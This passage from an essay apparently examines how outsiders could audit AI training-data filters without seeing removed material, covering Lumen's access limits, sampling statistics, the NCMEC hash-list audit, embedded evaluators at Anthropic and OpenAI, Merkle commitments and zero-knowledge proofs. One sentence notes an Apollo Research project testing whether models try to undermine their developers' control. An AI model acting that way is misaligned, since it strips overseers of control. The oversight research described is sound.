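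The leaks also exposed mistakes that the authorities hadn't admitted. The Thai list included an article in The Economist and hundreds of YouTube videos, some from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Keeping the lists secret had failed to hide the abuse sites, but until the leaks it had stopped the public from seeing what else the governments were blocking.

### How Lumen moved from open to restricted access

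The people who run Lumen, a Harvard database of requests to take down online content, have tried for more than twenty years to publish removals without advertising the removed material. Companies such as Google share the requests voluntarily. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* explains that a takedown request can make material disappear without a court case, so nobody outside would know about it. But a request has to identify its target, usually by web address. By December 2019 the database held about 12 million notices covering some 4.5 billion addresses, which made it a huge directory of material that someone wanted removed.

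Lumen has tightened access in stages. In *Written Statement of Adam Holland and Christopher Bavitz*, Holland and Bavitz (2019), who help run the project, explain that in 2015 it asked search engines not to index individual notices. From May 2019, ordinary visitors could see only the domain of each web address, such as "example.com", while approved researchers could still see the full address. Holland and Bavitz admit that these decisions caused "consternation" among users. Lumen (2020) announced further changes to what visitors could see without logging in.

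A member of the public can open one full notice per email address every 24 hours, according to Lumen's *Researchers*. Someone using one email address would need 27 years to read 10,000 notices. For sites that often host intimate images published without consent, Lumen may show full URLs only to researchers affiliated with it. These limits seem a good compromise for casual visitors, who can still check a notice they have read about but can't easily copy the directory.

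Serious research needs many notices at once, and it has uncovered abuse that a table of totals wouldn't have revealed. Holland and Bavitz report that the law professor Eugene Volokh examined about 700 court orders and related documents and found more than 120 that showed signs of false statements or fraud. In another study, two Israeli researchers analysed about 10,000 requests that Google had received as copyright complaints and found that only 34% raised copyright issues.

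### Who is shut out

In February 2026 a journalist asked Lumen for an access key to study one frequent sender of takedown notices. According to Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations*, Lumen replied the next day that the plans did not fit its "current goals and mission" and didn't answer a request to explain. Lumen's rules list journalism among the purposes it accepts, but they also let it refuse anyone for any reason, and they describe no appeal. This is the journalist's account, and Lumen may have had a good reason, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation.

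Access rules often exclude independent researchers before anyone reviews their applications. ICPSR, a large social science archive at the University of Michigan, says in *I am not affiliated with an academic or research institution* that self-employed people and others without an institution usually can't get restricted data, though it makes some exceptions for journalists and government employees. The rule has a purpose, because an institution can sign an agreement and discipline someone who breaks it. But applying it to safety-filtered datasets would exclude many of the people who look for faults in public datasets in their spare time.

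Researchers who belong to an institution may still be denied access. Databrary, a library of research videos, requires the institution to use an ethics board that meets standards equivalent to those in the United States, according to Databrary's *Institutions*. A small university in a poor country may not have one. If publishers of filtered datasets adopted this rule, they would tend to exclude the researchers who know best whether a filter treats their language or community badly. Trusted research environments could add another barrier by charging for computing. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to build the platform so that small laboratories can take part, but they expect usage fees to help cover its running costs.

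Delays can also shut people out. PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned in June that staffing changes would significantly delay applications. A student with a one-year project might run out of time while waiting.

A publisher that controls access to its data can turn away its critics. If LAION had restricted access to LAION-5B, it would have decided whether to admit the Stanford researchers who were about to expose its mistake. Even a fair publisher might refuse a critic for reasons that seemed sound. Scientists have made similar complaints about the committees at the National Institutes of Health, and suspect that some refusals were meant to block unpopular research.

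Bloomfield and colleagues would give such decisions to a neutral body that neither funds the scientists nor opposes them. A dataset publisher could similarly ask a university or an established archive to review applications, with a fixed deadline, written reasons and a published count of refusals. The reviewer would need enough staff to meet the deadline, and someone would have to keep paying those staff long after the publisher had moved on.

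## Can outsiders check a filter without seeing what it removed?

A developer can let outsiders check some of its claims about a filter while keeping the removed set private. Each method answers a narrower question than the data would, and each requires outsiders to trust somebody or something:

| Method | What outsiders must trust | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | The developer | How much the filter removed and how often it was wrong | Whether the figures are honest |
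| Appointed auditor | The auditor | Whether the developer's figures match the data | Anything outside the auditor's brief |
| Planted test documents | Whoever writes and plants them | The filter's recall on those documents | Its recall on other kinds of harmful text |
| Search tool | Its operator | Whether a particular text is in the dataset | Anything nobody thinks to search for |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software | That a stated calculation ran on fixed data | Whether the filter was any good |

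### Error rates from a sample

The filter in the invented collection removed 594,500 documents. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 of them at random, and reviewers judge 172 to be harmful. The estimated precision is 17.2%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.172 × 0.828 / 1,000) = 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The true figure is therefore probably between 14.9% and 19.5% (in this collection it is 16%). The margin hardly depends on the size of the removed set, so 1,000 documents would do about as well for 50 million removals.

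The formula accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers mistake 3% of harmless documents for harmful ones and miss 10% of the harmful ones. If 16% of the removed documents are harmful, these errors nearly cancel out and the reviewers report about 17%. But if the filter removes far too much and only 1% of the removed documents are harmful, the same reviewers report nearly 4%, no matter how many documents they read.

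Recall is harder to estimate because so few of the remaining documents are harmful. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 documents from the filtered dataset and find nothing harmful. As a rule of thumb, finding none in a sample of *n* means the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 0.3%, or about 298,000 missed documents. The filter caught 95,000, so its recall could be as low as 24%.

Reviewers learn more by reading documents that the filter almost removed. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of the filtered dataset contains 4,000 of the 5,000 harmful documents that the filter missed. A random sample of 10,000 documents from that 1% would include about 40 harmful ones, enough to estimate the total of 4,000 to within about a third. The estimate would leave out the other 1,000, which might include poison recipes written in heavy slang.

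Breaking the figures down by source, language and topic can show whose writing the filter wrongly removes. But very fine breakdowns can expose the removed items. If a row shows that the filter removed 90% of one small forum, people know where to look, and a row covering two Welsh pages about poisons on a named website almost identifies the pages. The developer can merge small rows, as statistical agencies do, but should also avoid publishing rows in which the filter removed nearly everything.

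Readers of such figures still have to trust the developer, who could discard an embarrassing sample and draw another.

### Auditors who see the files

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, shares a hash list of child sexual abuse material with technology companies. The companies can't view the files to check the list. NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) explains that the centre therefore invited bids for an independent audit and chose Concentrix, which moderates online content.

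Concentrix (2024) checked the whole list. Between October and December 2023, nine moderators reviewed each of the 538,922 images and videos twice, comparing them with the definition in US federal law. They confirmed all but 59. Fifty of these didn't meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC took all 59 off the list within five business days.

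The audit wasn't fully independent. Concentrix donated the work, which was worth $300,000, and its moderators used NCMEC's review system after NCMEC had trained them, though NCMEC gave no directions once they had started. Nine people did nearly 1.1 million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40% to 65% of their working time on them. With eight-hour days, that is about four to six seconds per review, including videos. Concentrix doesn't mention mixing in harmless files to check whether tired moderators would notice them. Still, even if the true error rate were a hundred times the reported rate, about 99% of the list would be correct.

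The audit measured only precision, not how much abuse material is missing from the list or whether a company using the list matches its own files correctly. A developer who filters images with an audited list, much as LAION used lists from other charities, would still have to show that the matching worked.

Nobody has audited the shared database of terrorist content as openly. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which large technology companies founded, runs a database of hashes that its members use to find terrorist images and videos. Only technology companies have access, according to GIFCT's *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022). Campaigners complained in a letter to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter that the database "cannot be objectively evaluated". They wanted to know whether it was censoring lawful speech or destroying evidence of war crimes.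 APC, a network of digital-rights groups, has put the letter online.

GIFCT later worked with START, an American centre for terrorism research, on ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that GIFCT planned to adopt the recommendations during 2025.

An audit like NCMEC's would be difficult for GIFCT's database because it contains only hashes. GIFCT refers questions about particular content to its member companies, so an auditor would have to collect the original files from them. The auditor would also need a definition of terrorist content, which is more disputed than the legal definition Concentrix used. An audit of a text filter would also require collecting the original documents if the developer had kept only fingerprints of what it removed.

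### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI developers have recently given outside evaluators much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic let six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, use its internal tools with access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to redact certain kinds of sensitive information.

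It isn't clear that this access covers training datasets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. "Training information" could mean the data or only the methods. Either way, METR's job is to assess Anthropic's safety practices and the risks from its models, and a data filter's mistakes are at most a small part of that.

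OpenAI followed in November, announcing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), include access to "training and evaluation data" where an evaluation needs it. But none of the four projects is about filtering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in a large training run, and the company Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

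An evaluator with this kind of access could easily audit a filter by labelling 1,000 removed documents and publishing the percentage that were harmful (the filter's precision). Readers wouldn't see the documents, but they may not see the evidence in other inside evaluations either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Publishing a filter's precision would probably help competitors much less.

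### Planting test documents

An outsider can also measure recall without seeing any of the real documents that were removed. Suppose a tester writes 200 documents that the filter ought to catch, and someone hides them in the original dataset before the filter runs. If 16 remain afterwards, recall on the test documents is 92%, give or take four percentage points. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to images of real bags. The tester can also plant harmless documents, such as first-aid advice on poisons, to see how many the filter wrongly removes.

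The result applies only to documents like those in the test. It can be as misleading as the high score Chen and colleagues' best classifier got on artificial examples.

Realistic documents for testing a filter can themselves be dangerous. Instructions for an imaginary poison such as velthane would be safe, but a filter that looks for the names of real poisons might miss them. The tester could instead use published papers, such as the WMDP biology collection, but the filter's score would be misleadingly high if the developer had trained it on those papers.

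The developer mustn't be able to recognise the planted test documents. This is difficult when the original dataset is public, because the test documents are the only ones missing from the public version. The tester therefore has to trust whoever runs the filter not to compare the two versions. Afterwards, someone also has to delete the 16 test documents that the filter missed.

Testers can check whether the matching step works by planting a harmless photograph in the dataset and adding its hash to the filter's hash list, since they can't plant illegal images. This test doesn't show whether the list is complete.

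### Searching the training data

A search tool lets outsiders check for particular texts without downloading the dataset. In 2023 the BigScience project released one for ROOTS, the 1.6 terabytes of text it used to train the multilingual language model BLOOM. Users can search for an exact phrase or for passages on a subject, and the tool shows short extracts.

Infini-gram, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, can count how often a phrase occurs in trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second. It uses a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow, so looking up a phrase is like finding a name in a phone book. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace, from 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's models and finds training documents that contain the same wording. If a model trained on filtered data gives someone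 part of a poison recipe, a tool like this could show whether the words came from a document the filter missed.

Searching the filtered dataset can prove that the filter missed a harmful text, but an empty result is only weak evidence that the filter worked, because the dataset may contain the same instructions in different words. Search also works only for people who know what to look for. A newspaper can check whether its own articles are still in the data, but no one can search for every harmless page that a filter might have removed. Users must also trust that the search tool's operator indexed the same data that the developer used for training.

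Someone who can search both the original and filtered datasets can reconstruct what was removed by comparing the results of repeated queries, so a search tool may need limits even if nobody can download the data.

### Fixing the data before the audit

A dishonest developer could show an auditor a cleaner dataset than the real one. To make later swaps detectable, the developer can publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code computed from the whole dataset. Any change to the data after that would produce a different code.

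*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual method, which is called a Merkle tree. For a dataset of four documents, it works like this:

1. The developer adds a secret random number to each document and computes four fingerprints, A, B, C and D.
2. The developer joins A and B and computes a fingerprint of the pair, then does the same with C and D.
3. The developer joins these two results and computes one last fingerprint, the root, and publishes it.

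To prove later that the third document was in the dataset, the developer shows the auditor that document, its random number, fingerprint D, and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The auditor repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the published root, without needing to see the other three documents. Even with 100 million documents, each proof needs only 27 other fingerprints, which take up less than a kilobyte.

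The random numbers are essential when the original dataset is public. Without them, an outsider could compute the fingerprint of every public document and compare it with any fingerprints the developer reveals. Some schemes, including the one in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), publish a separate commitment for every item. A developer who used plain fingerprints in such a scheme would reveal the entire removed set.

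Commitments can also stop a developer from choosing a flattering sample. The developer first commits to the removed set. A public lottery then picks 1,000 positions in it, and the auditor reads the documents at those positions.

But a commitment doesn't show that the data were genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies models against committed training data, doesn't cover attacks in which the developer forges the data or chooses them freely. This is less of a problem when the original dataset is public, because anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that the filter started from the right data.

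### Matching against a secret list

Suppose a child-protection group wants to check that a private image dataset contains no known abuse images. The group can't share its hash list, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the data. A method called private set intersection lets them compare the two without revealing either one.

A toy version uses remainders after dividing by 23. Suppose both sides have the same file, whose fingerprint is the number 3. The developer's secret number is 5 and the group's is 7:

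- The developer computes 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 13, and sends 13 to the group. The group computes 13⁷, which leaves 9.
- The group computes 3⁷, which leaves 2, and sends 2 to the developer. The developer computes 2⁵, which also leaves 9, and returns it.

The group now has 9 from both calculations, so it knows the files match. A file that only one side had would produce a number with no match. With numbers this small, either side could work out the other's secret by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. If the developer shuffles both its own numbers and the group's before sending them, the group learns how many files match but not which ones.

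Zero matches means that none of the files the developer submitted is on the list. The developer could have left some out, although the group could ask for proof that the submission matches an earlier commitment. The toy version also finds only identical files. GIFCT distinguishes between hashes for exact matches and perceptual hashes, which also match pictures that look alike. Finding a resized or cropped copy requires perceptual hashes and a more complicated method.

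In 2021 Apple announced a system that would use private matching to look for known abuse images among photos customers uploaded to iCloud. It abandoned the plan the next year, after critics warned that governments could have other material added to the secret list of images to match. Outsiders checking a dataset this way would also have to trust a list they couldn't see, so an audit like NCMEC's would help.

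### Proving that the filter ran

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, thinks they are identical. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So after 20 correct answers, Ben is sure the balls are different, but he still doesn't know which is red.

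A developer could use such a proof to show that it filtered a public dataset D as it claimed. It would first commit to the filtered dataset F and to the classifier. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for document x, and t the cut-off. The developer then proves that

F = {x in D : g(x) < t}

or, in words, that F contains every document in D that scored below the cut-off, and nothing else. To do this, the developer's computer turns each step of the filtering into equations. It encodes the results so that a single wrong step would disturb nearly the whole encoding, and the verifier checks it at a few random points. The verifier learns neither the classifier's weights nor which documents it removed.

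These proofs take far more computing than the work they prove. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved that they had trained small models on committed data, at a cost as low as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. They could then prove answers to questions about the hidden data, such as whether it contained copyrighted works. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training is much harder to prove than running a finished model, because it takes far longer and each step depends on the last.

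Checking a filter only requires proof that it ran correctly, so the best recent guide to the computation needed is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and several academic collaborators released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), it is meant to let customers check that a response came from the model they were promised. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on a model with 400 billion parameters. Proving a response took about 72 times as much processor time as producing it normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds.

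No one seems to have published measurements for a filter run on a whole web dataset, but these figures allow a rough guess. The *Deep Ignorance* filtering run cost an estimated $11,500, so a proof at 72 to 94 times that would cost between $0.8 million and $1.1 million. A prover designed for small classifiers might cost much less.

The developer could instead prove the filter's decisions on a random 1% of documents, for about $10,000. If it had secretly overruled the filter on 10,000 documents, the sample would include about 100 of them, but if it had done so on only 50, the sample would probably include none. The developer could also run the filter on a secure chip that certifies which program it ran, though outsiders would then have to trust the chip's maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends sampling for large streams of data, and full proofs for on-request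 audits where outsiders trust only the cryptography.

Proving that a filter ran doesn't show that it was a good filter. Even if Google had proved that it applied C4's word list perfectly, the filter would still have removed discussions of same-sex marriage. A filter that removed nothing would pass the same check. The proof also doesn't show that the developer trained its model on the filtered data.

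A more useful proof would show how well the filter performs on labelled test documents. The developer would commit to the classifier and prove that it ran the same classifier on both the real dataset and an auditor's test documents. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second on one processor, proving the results for 1,000 test documents of 1,024 tokens each would take under three hours and cost about $10, plus a one-off setup of 39 minutes. The auditor would learn the filter's precision and recall on the test without seeing the classifier's weights or any removed documents. But the auditor would still have to choose test documents that resemble those the filter is used on, and decide which of them count as harmful.
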